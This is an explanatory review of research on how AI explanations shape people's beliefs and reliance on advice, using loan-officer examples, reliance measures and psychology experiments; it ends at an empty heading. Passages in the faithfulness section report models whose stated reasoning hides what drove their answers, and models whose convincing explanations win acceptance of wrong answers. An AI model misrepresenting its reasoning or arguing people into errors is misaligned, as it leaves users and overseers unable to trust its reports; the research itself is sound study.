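# How machine explanations change what people believe and how they read AI advice

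## What machine explanations are and which beliefs they can change

A machine explanation is anything an AI system shows a person to say why it gave its advice or why the person should believe that advice. Banks and hospitals use systems that recommend a decision but leave the final choice to a person. Designers add explanations hoping to help people use the recommendations better. The field that builds and tests these explanations is called explainable AI.

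A loan officer, for example, may receive a system's advice to reject an application. The officer can accept the advice or overrule it, with little to go on except the file and past experience with the system. The system then adds that the factor that weighed most was the applicant's three job changes in two years. The advice hasn't changed, but the explanation may change how the officer sees the applicant, people who change jobs, the system, or their own first impression of the file. If the advice is wrong, the explanation might expose the mistake or make the officer more likely to accept it.

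### How the reasons are made

The line about job changes is a feature attribution put into words. A feature attribution gives each input a number for how much it moved the prediction. For example, job changes might count 0.31 towards rejection and income 0.12 against it. LIME and SHAP are two common methods. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the application, runs the system on each one and fits a simple weighted sum to the outputs. The weights in that sum are the explanation. SHAP adds the inputs one at a time, in many different orders, and averages how much each one shifts the prediction.

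A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have reversed the advice, such as a somewhat higher income. To make one, a program searches for a small change to the application that reverses the output.

Language models can also give their reasons in prose. A reasoning trace is the text that such a model produces before its answer. The officer will seldom see the trace itself. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a documentation page for its Claude models, states that the readable text is always a summary written by a different model, and that recent models return no summary unless a developer asks for one. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, also withholds the raw reasoning text from developers. A person who reads "the model's reasoning" in a current product may well be reading a summary that another model wrote.

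To produce a post-hoc explanation, someone gives a language model a case and a verdict already reached, and asks it to justify the verdict. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Haduong and Smith (2024) used this method in an experiment where people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. A simple classifier supplied the verdicts and ChatGPT wrote the reasons. They note that ChatGPT could have justified either verdict on the same review.

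A model gives a two-sided explanation when it is prompted for arguments both for and against. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) proposes something similar for medicine, in which the model lays out the clinical evidence that supports or challenges each candidate diagnosis and the doctor decides.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it describes what actually produced the system's answer, and plausible if it convinces people. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) criticized researchers for repeatedly conflating the two. It gave the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind to show that judge. Post-hoc text explanations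 are not guaranteed to be faithful, because a generator trained on human-written explanations learns to imitate them.

Reasoning traces can misrepresent how a model reached its answer, even though they come before the answer and the model can draw on them. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes a model that received a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. Analysis of the model's internal activity showed that it had worked backwards, producing an intermediate value of 0.8 because that value led to 4. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 result by Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models that relied on a hint mentioned it less than 20% of the time.

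*Would this change your answer?* (2026) found that a model's stated reasoning can leave out what influenced its answer on ordinary requests, as well as in artificial tests with planted hints. In one case, a model's background knowledge overrode the user's explicit request, and the reasoning gave no sign of it.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) presents evidence on the other side. It had some models predict the behaviour of others, with and without those models' explanations of their own behaviour. The explanations improved predictions for every model tested, and for the best ones they corrected roughly a third of the wrong predictions. The two sets of findings are compatible, because an explanation can be informative about how a model generally decides and still omit what decided this application, which is the part the loan officer needs.

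Even a faithful explanation might not help the officer catch the system's errors. A faithful account of a wrong rejection will look sensible to an officer who shares the system's bias against people who change jobs. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon do better with these highlights because they would learn that highlighted punctuation signals an error, even though every highlight misdescribes how the system works. We can therefore find out whether explanations help people catch errors only by testing them with people.

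### Four beliefs

The most obvious belief that could change is about the case itself, such as how likely this applicant is to default. The advice alone can change that belief, and the reasons given for it may change it further.

An explanation can also change what the officer believes about the world. An officer who reads all week that job changes count against applicants may come to think that job-changers default more often, and apply that belief to files no system has assessed. If the system has learned a false pattern, the officer may come to believe it too. Kevin Bauer and colleagues set out to measure such changes in belief using apartment prices.

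Explanations can also change beliefs about the system, both how it works and how good it is. These can change separately from beliefs about the case. An officer may find the rule about job changes crude and think less of the system for using it, yet still view the applicant a little less favourably. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that people who used the system's explanations more in their decisions also said they relied on the system more (a small correlation, r = 0.26), whereas those who used the underlying evidence more said they relied on it less. It is hard to tell whether the explanations raised people's opinion of the system or people who already thought well of it were more likely to use them.

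The last belief is the officer's belief about their own ability. To overrule advice, an officer needs some confidence in their own reading of the file, and a fluent reason for following the advice can lower that confidence whether or not the reason is good.

### Two hypotheses

The hypothesis is that explanations change how people process advice, and that this change could help them spot wrong advice. An officer given only a recommendation can compare it with their own conclusion, but one also given a reason can check that reason against the file. If the screen gives frequent job changes as the main reason and the file shows one employer for nine years, the officer has found a data error that the word "reject" alone would not have revealed. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, describe the same process more generally, suggesting that people may notice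 that an explanation breaks a basic rule of the task and turn the advice down. This can work only if explanations of wrong advice differ visibly from explanations of right advice, a condition that formal models make exact.

The rival hypothesis is that explanations mainly persuade. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines plausibility as the power to convince people of a prediction, whether or not the prediction is correct. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) concludes from earlier experiments with long written explanations that people tend to believe the plausible-sounding ones without looking closely at their accuracy or logic. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite studies in which people found language models' explanations persuasive even when the answer was wrong, which some researchers call "adversarial helpfulness". Schemmer and colleagues note that people sometimes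 treat the presence of an explanation as a general sign of competence, in which case its content hardly matters and it may persuade people who haven't read it.

Past studies give the rival view some support. According to *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), explanations had often failed to help people follow right advice and resist wrong advice, and in many studies had made people worse at this, though some experiments found benefits.

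Both hypotheses predict that people will accept right advice more often when it comes with an explanation. They differ on wrong advice, which people should accept less often if explanations expose errors and more often if explanations persuade. A measure that combines right and wrong advice will obscure this difference.

### Measuring the difference: RAIR and RSR

Schemmer and colleagues devised a pair of measures that keeps the two kinds of advice apart. Each person first answers alone, then sees the advice, then answers again. The first answer is essential. Without it, a researcher who sees an officer agree with correct advice cannot tell whether the advice changed the officer's mind or merely matched it. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers people who start wrong and receive right advice. Relative self-reliance (RSR) covers people who start right and receive wrong advice. Written as ratios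 of counts, the form that *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) also uses, they are:

RAIR = (start wrong, get right advice, switch to it) ÷ (start wrong, get right advice)

RSR = (start right, get wrong advice, hold firm) ÷ (start right, get wrong advice)

Both measures run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. An invented example shows how they can diverge. Sixty loan officers each judge one application, and in every case the system disagrees with the officer's first answer. The system is right in 40 cases and the officer in 20. The experiment then runs again with explanations added.

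| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Start wrong, get right advice (40): switch | 28 | 34 |
| RAIR | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Start right, get wrong advice (20): hold firm | 8 | 5 |
| RSR | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Correct final answers (of 60) | 36 | 39 |

Accuracy rises from 60% to 65%, so a bank that looked only at accuracy would keep the explanations. But the officers now catch 5 of the system's 20 errors, down from 8. The number of correct answers is 40 × RAIR + 20 × RSR, so a gain in RAIR can outweigh an equal loss in RSR. If the group sizes were swapped and the officers' behaviour stayed the same, the explanations would lower the total from 30 to 27, because the system would be wrong more often.

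With explanations, the officers follow the system more but are no better at telling good advice from bad. Without explanations, they accept 70% of correct advice and 60% of wrong advice. With explanations, they accept 85% and 75%, so the gap is still ten points. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) bases its formal definition of reliance on this distinction between how often a person follows advice and how well they tell one situation from another.

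An experiment on used-car prices produced a result much like the invented case. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged whether asking prices were reasonable, with advice that was right 75% of the time. One group saw only the overall advice. Another also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the specifications, with a written explanation for each. The second group was more accurate (66.9% against 61.8%) but overrode less of the wrong advice (35.4% against 43.8%). Always following the advice would have given 75% accuracy. Showing the separate verdicts reduced overriding more clearly than adding explanations did. Averaged over the whole experiment, explanations raised acceptance of right advice from 69.9% to 74.6%, while overriding of wrong advice changed little, from 40.0% to 37.7%. Because people saw the advice from the start,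 the experiment gives acceptance rates but not RAIR or RSR.

The two measures can also move in opposite directions in experiments that do record a first answer. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples produced a higher RAIR than feature attributions alone, but a lower RSR than no explanation.

Like accuracy, trust is a poor guide to how people rely on advice. Schemmer and colleagues tested their measures on 200 people who sorted genuine hotel reviews from fake ones; half of the participants saw LIME highlights. RAIR was 29.6% without highlights and 38.9% with them, a difference of borderline statistical significance, while RSR barely differed (71.9% and 69.5%). Average trust in the system, on a seven-point scale, was 4.45 without highlights and 4.40 with them. A researcher who measured only trust would have concluded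 that the highlights had no effect. People may also trust a system highly just because it agrees with them, as Raees and Papangelis (2026) observe in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*. Their review excluded studies that measured only accuracy, agreement or switching. Even among the 22 studies that remained, 16 reported accuracy but only 10 reported RAIR and 9 reported RSR.

RAIR and RSR also have a gap, because they leave out every case in which the advice matches the person's first answer. This is reasonable, since nobody can tell in those cases whether the person relied on the advice or on their own judgment. But it also excludes cases in which both are wrong, such as when an officer wrongly plans to reject an applicant and the system wrongly agrees. An explanation might have exposed the shared error or made the officer more confident in it, and neither effect would change RAIR or RSR.

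## Psychology experiments on explanations given by people

In 1977 Lee Ross and three colleagues asked people to read a psychiatric patient's case history and then explain something the patient might have done later in life, such as committing suicide or contributing to the Peace Corps, a US volunteer programme. Although everyone knew the event was hypothetical, those who had explained it came to think the patient was more likely to do it.

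Koehler (1991), in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, reviewed experiments of this kind and concluded that people who explain or imagine a possibility become more confident that it is true. Hirt and Markman (1995), in *Multiple Explanation*, list experiments that found this effect for elections, sports results and people's own chances of solving puzzles, including one in which the extra confidence remained a week later.

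### Why explaining something makes it seem true

Suppose a bank asks a loan officer to explain why an applicant might default. In Koehler's account, the officer begins by assuming that the applicant does default. Under that assumption, the applicant's three job changes look like signs of unreliability, though they could also be read as signs of ambition. The officer then searches the file for more facts that fit and finds some. By the end, the file seems to fit a default rather well. But the officer hasn't tried the same exercise with repayment, and so doesn't notice that the file would fit repayment just as well. On Koehler's view, any task that makes a person treat a hypothesis as true, not just explaining it, will raise confidence in it at the expense of the alternatives.

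The older and more common account relies on memory. People often judge how likely something is by how easily examples or arguments come to mind, which Tversky and Kahneman called the availability heuristic. An officer who has just written three reasons for default can easily recall them, but has no similar list for repayment.

Both accounts predict that a single explanation will bias judgment, so Hirt and Markman looked for differences in what removes the bias. In their first study, 307 students read about two firefighters, one successful and one not, and then estimated how risk-taking relates to success in the job. Each firefighter had given two risky and two cautious answers on a test, so the records showed no relationship. On a scale from 1 (strongly negative) to 13 (strongly positive), students who explained nothing averaged 8.24. Those who first explained why risk-takers might do better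 averaged 10.12, and those who explained why they might do worse averaged 5.87. Both groups that gave these explanations were about as confident in their estimates as everyone else.

Other students explained one relationship and then a different one. Their averages fell between 8.24 and 8.93, and Hirt and Markman could not distinguish these from the average for students who had explained nothing.

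The second study, with 548 students and two fictional football teams, separated an explanation's effect on memory from its effect on judgment. Some students explained a narrow win by one team and then a convincing win by the same team. Their recall was still biased towards that team, but their predictions no longer were. An explanation can evidently stop biasing people's predictions while their memory of the evidence stays biased, which favours Koehler's account of how the bias ends. Memory may still help to produce the bias, because among students who explained only one result, those who recalled more facts in a team's favour also rated its chances higher (r = 0.49).

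For the third study, Hirt and Markman recruited 115 baseball fans during the 1993 season and asked them how likely the Montreal Expos were to win their division. Fans who explained nothing gave the Expos a 46% chance, and fans who explained an Expos win gave them 69%. Those who also explained a win by the St. Louis Cardinals gave the Expos 45%, but those who also explained a win by the Florida Marlins, a new team that nobody expected to do well, gave them 64%. The second explanation helped only when people found the alternative plausible. If the same holds for two-sided machine explanations, a weak argument against the system's answer will do little to reduce people's belief in it.

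### Receiving an explanation from someone else

The people in these experiments wrote their own explanations, whereas a person using an AI system usually reads one. A reader might also assume the claim is true while following the reasons for it, and Koehler's mechanism would then apply. Unlike a writer, though, a reader also learns that somebody else was able to explain the claim.

*The impact of explanations as communicative acts on belief in a claim* (Tešić and Hahn, 2023) reports five online experiments on how an explanation affects people's confidence in a claim. All five used the same topics: how the Black Death ended, how vaccines build immunity, how medical workers catch Ebola, why China's population grew despite the one-child policy, and Switzerland's armed neutrality in the Second World War. Some people read only a claim, for instance that quarantines ended the Black Death. Others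 also read a short explanation of how that would have worked, with healthy people staying indoors and the rich fleeing to the country. Everyone then rated their confidence in the claim from 0 to 100%.

In the first experiment, the claim had no named source. From the second onwards, a character such as "Dave" made the claim in a conversation and, in one condition, explained it when a colleague asked how it worked. In the last two experiments, Dave was either a senior researcher on pandemics or a high-school student doing a project, and the other topics had similar pairs of experts and novices.

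| Experiment | Participants | Source of the claim | Confidence in claim alone | Confidence with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 130 | Not named | 58.9% | 70.0% |
| 2 | 52 | Speaker in a conversation | 51.0% | 61.7% |
| 3 | 121 | Speaker in a conversation | 53.8% | 69.6% |
| 4 | 161 | Novice | 48.5% | 60.5% |
| 4 | 161 | Expert | 67.3% | 73.3% |
| 5 | 959 | Novice | 49.0% | 60.3% |
| 5 | 959 | Expert | 64.8% | 70.0% |

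An explanation raised confidence in every experiment. It also improved people's opinion of the speaker. In the second experiment, an explanation raised ratings of the speaker's reliability from 45.0% to 58.4%. People might have copied their rating for confidence into the one for reliability, or the reverse, so in the third experiment Tešić and Hahn asked each person for only one of the two. Reliability ratings still rose, from 52.5% to 62.7%.

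The researchers then tested whether the explanation raised belief in the claim by making the speaker seem more reliable. In the second experiment, after they controlled for how reliable each participant found the speaker, the explanation had no detectable effect of its own. Perceived reliability accounted for about 90% of the link between explanation and belief. This suggests that an explanation persuades largely by making the explainer look competent.

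The 90% figure depends on the speaker's reputation influencing belief in the claim, but some of the influence clearly runs the other way. In the third experiment, 11 of the 30 people who rated the speaker after reading the unexplained vaccination claim wrote that it matched what they already knew. These 11 trusted the speaker because they believed the claim, and rated the speaker's reliability at 86% on average. The fourth and fifth experiments give firmer evidence that reputation affects belief, because Tešić and Hahn assigned the speaker's expertise at random and found that experts were more convincing. This doesn't prove that explanations work through reputation.

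The fifth experiment tested how expertise and explanation combine. In the fourth, an explanation had added 12 points for novices and 6 for experts, but the sample was too small to rule out chance. Tešić and Hahn therefore repeated it with about 240 people in each group. The explanation added 11.3 points for novices and 5.2 for experts, and the difference between these gains was statistically significant. In terms of odds, an explanation multiplied the average for a novice's claim by about 1.6 and for an expert's claim by about 1.3, so the smaller gain for experts isn't only because they had less room to rise. The average for a claim that a novice explained (60.3%) was close to the average for one that an expert asserted without explanation (64.8%).

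It is reasonable for readers to believe people a little more when they can explain a claim, provided that false claims are harder to explain well than true ones. Someone who can describe how quarantines would have stopped a plague, for example, probably knows more about the subject than someone who can't. The experiments did not test whether false claims are harder to explain well, because Tešić and Hahn did not compare them with true ones. They also used only explanations that readers in an earlier study had rated as good (between 5.1 and 6.4 out of 7), and they suspect that poor explanations might lower belief.

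Prior knowledge also limits the effect. People who already knew the topic, as many did with vaccines, gave high ratings with or without an explanation. Tešić and Hahn cite earlier findings that people with strong opinions are hard to persuade with explanations, and Hirt and Markman found the same with baseball. Among fans who explained only an Expos win, those who knew more about the sport gave the Expos a lower chance of winning (r = −0.41).

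### What makes an explanation believable

People also judge explanations by their form. Philosophers and psychologists call qualities such as simplicity (needing few causes) and scope (accounting for many observations) "explanatory virtues". Pennington and Hastie, whose research Tešić and Hahn describe, similarly found that jurors were more confident in a verdict when the evidence made a better story.

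*How Does Explanatory Virtue Determine Probability Estimation?* (Shimojo, Miwa and Terai, 2020) cites Lombrozo's 2007 finding that people tend to prefer an explanation with fewer causes even when it is less probable to begin with. The paper's first experiment compared simplicity with scope. In it, 221 students read descriptions of patients and estimated how likely each patient was to have an invented disease. Each case involved one disease or two, and the description stated how common the disease was or how often the two occurred together.

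Scope had by far the largest influence, accounting for roughly 20% to 55% of the variation in answers across three versions of the task. The stated frequency of the disease accounted for less than 5%, and the number of diseases had no detectable effect. Simplicity had more influence in a second experiment, after Shimojo and colleagues had instructed students about the structure of the explanations. In the first experiment, the students may have had little need to use simplicity as a clue to probability because the text already stated the probability.

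Favouring wide scope is often sensible, since a disease that accounts for two observed symptoms has more support than one that accounts for a single symptom. In one version of the task, however, every patient had one observed symptom, and some of the diseases also predicted a second symptom that the doctor had no equipment to test for. The students rated those diseases as less likely, which was a mistake because an untested symptom is no evidence either way.

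A loan officer who reasons this way would find a rejection more convincing if its explanation covered everything odd in the file, and less convincing if it implied something that wasn't in the file. Neither reaction would help the officer much in predicting whether the applicant will repay.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

Producing an explanation can also lower confidence. In 2002 Rozenblit and Keil showed that people think they understand how everyday things work better than they do, and that trying to explain those things brings this home to them. Gaviria and Corredor (2024), in *Understanding, fast and shallow*, describe the procedure:

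1. People learn to use a seven-point scale of understanding, with examples of shallow, partial and deep knowledge.
2. They rate how well they understand 48 things, such as a zipper or a can opener.
3. They write a step-by-step causal explanation of how four of them work.
4. They answer a question that requires knowing the mechanism, and then read an expert's explanation.
5. They rate their understanding again.

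People's ratings of their own understanding fall by about half a standard deviation (d = 0.49) after they try to explain something, according to a calculation from two of the original studies that Gaviria and Corredor cite. People are more overconfident about mechanisms than about film plots, facts such as capital cities, or procedures such as cooking pasta. Fisher and Keil found that even graduates overestimated their ability to explain topics from their own field of study, though not everyday devices.

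This finding is compatible with Koehler's because the two concern different beliefs. Koehler's effect is on people's confidence that a claim is true, and Rozenblit and Keil's is on how well people think they understand a mechanism. Someone listing reasons why an applicant might default can stop after a few good ones without difficulty, but someone who has to describe every step in how a zipper works soon reaches one they can't describe. An officer could therefore finish an explanation more certain that the applicant will default but less certain that they understand why people default.

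Researchers disagree about what causes the illusion. The usual account is that people mistake knowing roughly what kind of thing a device is for knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that ordinary language adds to the confusion, because "How does this work?" can mean "How do I use this?" as well as "What is the mechanism?" If so, some people who first rate their understanding of a zipper highly are correctly reporting that they can use one. Gaviria and Corredor tested whether people overrate their understanding of topics they feel they ought to know about. They asked 255 students about national history and found no direct effect of this social pressure, or of keeping the students' memory busy while they made their ratings. Explaining may also make people more modest in general. *A Two-Effects Model of Explanation on Exposing the Illusion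 of Understanding* cites recent evidence that trying to explain one phenomenon can expose people's illusion of understanding a different one.

Most people who receive an explanation never take the test in step 3. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* argues that learners are especially likely to overestimate their understanding when someone else explains, because they assume that if they can follow what happens, they know the mechanism. Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil (2026), in *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, add an illusion about the explainer, in which the recipient assumes that the explainer understands well and has given a correct and complete account. They also warn that a model that predicts well seems to explain well, and they give ChatGPT as an example of a system that often predicts well but that almost nobody understands. Heck (2026),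 in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, questions whether "illusion" is the right word for scientists, since every explanation is incomplete and a scientist can accept one provisionally. A loan officer can do the same, but only if they remember that "three job changes" is a small part of how the system reached its answer.

### Reasons that add nothing

In 1978 Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz tested whether people would agree to a request that came with an empty reason, which they called "placebic". An experimenter asked people who were about to use a university photocopier to let him or her go first. When the experimenter had five pages to copy, 60% agreed if they heard no reason, 94% if they heard that the experimenter was in a rush, and 93% if they heard the empty reason "because I have to make copies". When the experimenter had twenty pages, the empty reason had no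 effect. Only 24% agreed with or without it, compared with 42% for the real reason.

Later work weakened the conclusion that people respond to small requests without thinking. In 1985 Valerie Folkes repeated the photocopier request with various reasons and found that people were less willing to give way when the reason was something the requester could have controlled, so they must have taken in the reason. The photocopier experiments also measured whether people did a favour, which someone may do out of politeness without believing anything new.

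Evidence about how explanations affect belief comes from experiments that added irrelevant material to them. Tešić and Hahn describe a 2008 experiment by Weisberg and colleagues in which irrelevant neuroscience made bad explanations more satisfying to non-experts. In a second experiment, bad explanations with the neuroscience scored about as well as good ones without it. Eriksson found in 2012 that non-experts rated research summaries more highly when they contained equations that made no sense. Tešić and Hahn suggest that the neuroscience made readers think the explanation came from an expert. If so, readers were using the content to judge the source, and it misled them.

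### From human to machine explanations

Koehler's effect probably applies to AI advice, because advice gives the user a single hypothesis, and reasons can lead the user to read the case as if that hypothesis were true. Hirt and Markman mention a 1994 experiment by Koehler in which people who came up with their own hypotheses before making predictions considered more alternatives and were less overconfident than people who only evaluated a hypothesis given to them. An officer who reaches a view before seeing the advice may likewise consider more alternatives and be less overconfident. Experiments that measure RAIR and RSR require a first answer from everyone, so they might understate how strongly explanations sway people who see the advice straight away.

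Tešić and Hahn used short causal stories about the world as explanations. A language model's written reasons look much the same, but with a feature attribution, users have to work out the causal story themselves. The experiments on human explanations are therefore a better guide to how people respond to written reasons than to how they respond to feature attributions.

It is less clear how people rate a machine as a source. If they treat an unfamiliar system as a novice, Tešić and Hahn's results imply that explanations will increase belief most for the systems whose competence people doubt most. But users can check a machine's advice against outcomes, which participants in these experiments could not do with Dave. A loan officer who sees hundreds of recommendations and eventually learns which borrowers repaid can find out whether the system's advice tends to be good when its explanations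 are.

Without such feedback, people may judge a machine's explanations the way they have learned to judge each other's. A good explanation from a person is some evidence of knowledge, because it is usually hard to give one without knowing the subject. But Haduong and Smith noted that a language model can justify either verdict on the same case. If its reasons for wrong verdicts are as good as its reasons for right ones, readers who treat them like a knowledgeable colleague's reasons will become more confident in the verdict whether it is right or wrong.

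## Formal models of when an explanation can reveal an error

Suppose a lending system gives the right recommendation 80% of the time, and its reasons look sound for 90% of the right recommendations. A loan officer who knows nothing else about the applicant reads the reasons and finds them sound. The officer's confidence in the recommendation should now depend on how often wrong recommendations also come with sound-looking reasons. The table compares two possible rates for 1,000 recommendations, 800 of them right.

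| | Reasons look sound for 90% of wrong advice | Reasons look sound for 45% of wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Sound-looking reasons: right and wrong advice | 720 and 180 | 720 and 90 |
| Chance that this advice is right | 80% | 89% |
| Flawed-looking reasons: right and wrong advice | 80 and 20 | 80 and 110 |
| Chance that this advice is right | 80% | 42% |

In the first column, the officer learns nothing from the reasons, however good they are, and would be wrong to become more confident after reading them. In the second, sound reasons are twice as common with right advice as with wrong advice, so by Bayes' rule they double the odds that the advice is right, from 4 to 1 to 8 to 1:

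odds after reading = odds before × (share of right advice with sound reasons ÷ share of wrong advice with sound reasons)

The difference must also be large enough to change a decision. In the second column, an officer who overrules the system whenever its reasons look flawed makes 830 correct decisions instead of 800. But if the reasons looked sound for 70% of wrong advice, advice whose reasons looked flawed would still be right 57% of the time, and the officer should follow it.

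### What an explanation can add to a prediction

In *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) worked out what people need to know before an explanation can help them find errors. In their framework, the true rule f gives the correct answer for every case, and the model g gives the system's prediction. The error z is 1 when the two differ and 0 otherwise. People's beliefs about all three depend on their task intuitions, H, which can be wrong. In prostate cancer diagnosis, a doctor's intuitions include where the prostate is and that dark areas on a scan may be tumours.

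Chen and colleagues draw these relationships as a diagram of causes and effects and add an operator called "show", which stands for letting a person see something. Showing an officer the prediction makes the officer's belief about the prediction correct and removes every other influence on that belief. The officer still has to decide what to believe about the applicant. The officer might decide that the system is reliable and adopt its answer, or might first judge the applicant and use that judgment to decide whether the system is right. Researchers who see only the officer's final answer can't tell which happened.

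For some tasks, such as naming the object in a photograph, people already know the answer and will recognize a wrong prediction as soon as they see it. The main results concern tasks such as lending, where they don't:

- **Theorem 1.** If people can't see the prediction, an explanation that comes from g alone can help them work out what g predicts.
- **Theorem 2.** If people can see the prediction, an explanation that comes from g alone can't improve their understanding of the true answer or of the model's error any further, unless they have task intuitions.
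- **Corollary.** Without assumptions about people's intuitions, a person and a system together can't do better than both the person alone and the system alone. Researchers call doing better than both "complementary performance".

The proof relies on explanations being produced without using the true answer. LIME, SHAP and counterfactual programs all work this way, by running the model or looking inside it. Someone who knew the case and the model completely could work out the explanation unaided, and so would learn nothing new about the truth from it. Since real users don't know the model completely, Chen and colleagues also assume that no further information in g could improve the prediction. A person who knows nothing about the task can then do no better than follow the prediction.

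Their example is an alien sorting articles by topic without knowing any human language. The system labels an article "sports" and highlights the word "basketball". The alien learns that the system connects this string of characters with sports, as Theorem 1 allows, but it doesn't know whether basketball is a sport, so it can't tell whether the label is right. Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary highlights fell on punctuation whenever the answer was wrong, so they could help even the alien once it had some feedback. This is consistent with the theorem, because a program could choose such highlights only if it had information about which answers were wrong. Chen and colleagues recommend building this kind of information into explanations, for example by stating how accurate the model usually is when it relies on a particular word.

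Theorem 2's claim about error seems too strong. Suppose the factors for and against a loan almost cancel out in a feature attribution. The model's answer may still be its best guess, but close calls are usually less reliable, and the alien could learn this without knowing any human language. The corollary still holds, because the alien should follow the advice anyway, just as the officer should when the advice has a 57% chance of being right.

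Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, prove a similar result for a person at the opposite extreme, an ideal reasoner who knows exactly how cases, predictions and outcomes go together. If R is the best performance such a reasoner can achieve with the information in brackets, then:

R(case, prediction, explanation) = R(case, prediction)

The explanation adds no information beyond the case and the prediction, because a program computed it from them. It can therefore help real people only because they are limited in how well they process information. An officer who can't weigh forty entries in a file may be able to weigh three highlighted ones, or may estimate how likely the prediction is to be right by checking whether those three fit what the officer knows about lending. Guo and colleagues add that someone with no relevant knowledge can do neither and needs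 direct information, such as the probability that the prediction is correct. Together, the two papers imply that ordinary feature attributions can help only people who know something about the task but haven't already used everything in the file.

### Two kinds of useful intuition

Chen and colleagues describe two kinds of intuition that can make an explanation useful. The first is about relevance, meaning which factors the system should use. If a system predicts that a defendant will reoffend and the explanation highlights race, a judge who thinks race should play no part has a reason to doubt the prediction. The second is about mechanism, meaning whether a factor should raise or lower the prediction. Education is a relevant factor, but a judge who believes that educated people reoffend less will distrust a system that predicts a higher risk because a defendant has a degree.

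These intuitions help only if odd-looking reasons accompany wrong answers more often than right ones. Chen and colleagues describe a possible exception, a system for detecting fake hotel reviews that relied on the word "Chicago", which most people would consider irrelevant. The fake reviews in its data came from paid writers describing Chicago hotels they had not stayed in, and people who invent a stay are less likely to mention details such as a street or neighbourhood. The word was therefore a real clue, and people who trusted their intuition would have rejected good advice. Chen and colleagues suggest that explanations could teach people such patterns and so help them with later cases.

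To test the role of intuitions, the researchers asked 242 people to judge from age and education whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Each person saw eight profiles, each with a made-up prediction and a made-up highlight on the fact that had supposedly decided it. The main analysis covers 70 people who believed that income rises with age and education and that education matters more.

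| Prediction | Highlighted fact | People who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| What education would suggest | Education | 90.7% |
| What education would suggest | Age | 83.6% |
| The opposite | Age | 25.0% |
| The opposite | Education | 22.1% |

The prediction affected agreement far more than the highlight did. Only the first two rows isolate the effect of the explanation, because their predictions are the same. People were 7 percentage points less likely to agree when the highlight made no sense, as when it gave age as the reason a 24-year-old with a master's degree was predicted to have a high income. Most of the drop came from predictions about young graduates like this one, where agreement fell from 85.7% to 74.3%. For predictions about people in their late forties who had left education after middle school, it fell only from 95.7% to 92.9%.

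This result shows that an explanation can make people doubt a prediction. It doesn't show that explanations help people find errors, because the researchers measured agreement instead of accuracy and gave everyone an explanation.

They also tried to stop 106 of the participants from relying on intuition by showing them "feature A" and "feature B", with values such as 0.85, instead of age and education. They report that this group agreed with the system more than the others (70.6% against 54.3%), as the theory predicts. But their appendix puts this group's agreement rate between 39% and 49% on every profile, with an average of 45%, which would reverse the result. The comparison can't count as evidence for the theory until someone resolves this discrepancy.

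### Explanations written by language models

Theorem 2 assumes that the explanation comes from the model alone and that nothing in the model could improve the prediction. These assumptions are reasonable for LIME and SHAP, which only describe how a prediction responds to its inputs. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their framework needs substantial work before it covers systems that generate text.

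A language model's explanation can contain facts that aren't in the case. The model might look up and quote a lending rule that a loan officer has never read, and the officer can check this outside information at its source. The explanation can also contain reasoning steps that the officer can check. Suppose the explanation lists the applicant's income as $3,000 a month and debt payments as $1,200, then concludes that debts take up 60% of income. Even a new officer can see that the figure should be 40%. The model might also correct the mistake if asked to check its work, which would mean that its first answer was not the best it could give.

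The assumption therefore fails for at least some written explanations. The reader still has to know something, since the alien couldn't check the sum either, but arithmetic or careful reading may be enough. The reader may not need task intuitions, which Chen and colleagues distinguish from general abilities like these.

An experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) fits this account. People answered questions from the LSAT, the admission test for US law schools, with help from a model that was right 60% of the time.

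| What people saw | Agreed with right predictions | Recovered from wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Prediction and the model's probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| Prediction and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Prediction and a language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% |

With language-model explanations, people did better both when the model's prediction was right and when it was wrong, and only this group was more accurate than the model alone. If the explanations had merely persuaded people to agree with the model, they would have corrected fewer of its wrong predictions. But arguments about LSAT questions are unusually easy to check, because the text of the question contains everything needed to answer it, whereas a loan file doesn't show whether the applicant will repay.

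People who check factual claims can also compare an explanation with the evidence. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, one participant reported spotting errors in the AI's logic by reading its explanations. Participants said they had used the explanations in 55.5% of cases where the system was right and 48.1% of cases where it was wrong. The difference is in the useful direction but small.

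Language models don't automatically write explanations that readers can check. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) proposes a measure of how well a model's justifications help people tell its right answers from its wrong ones. The two columns of the lending example differ in this same property. Improving the justifications on this measure required rewriting them with outside information suited to the subject. The paper also cites a recent finding that leading models have information about themselves that doesn't make their justifications easier to verify.

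### Explanations that make an answer easier to check

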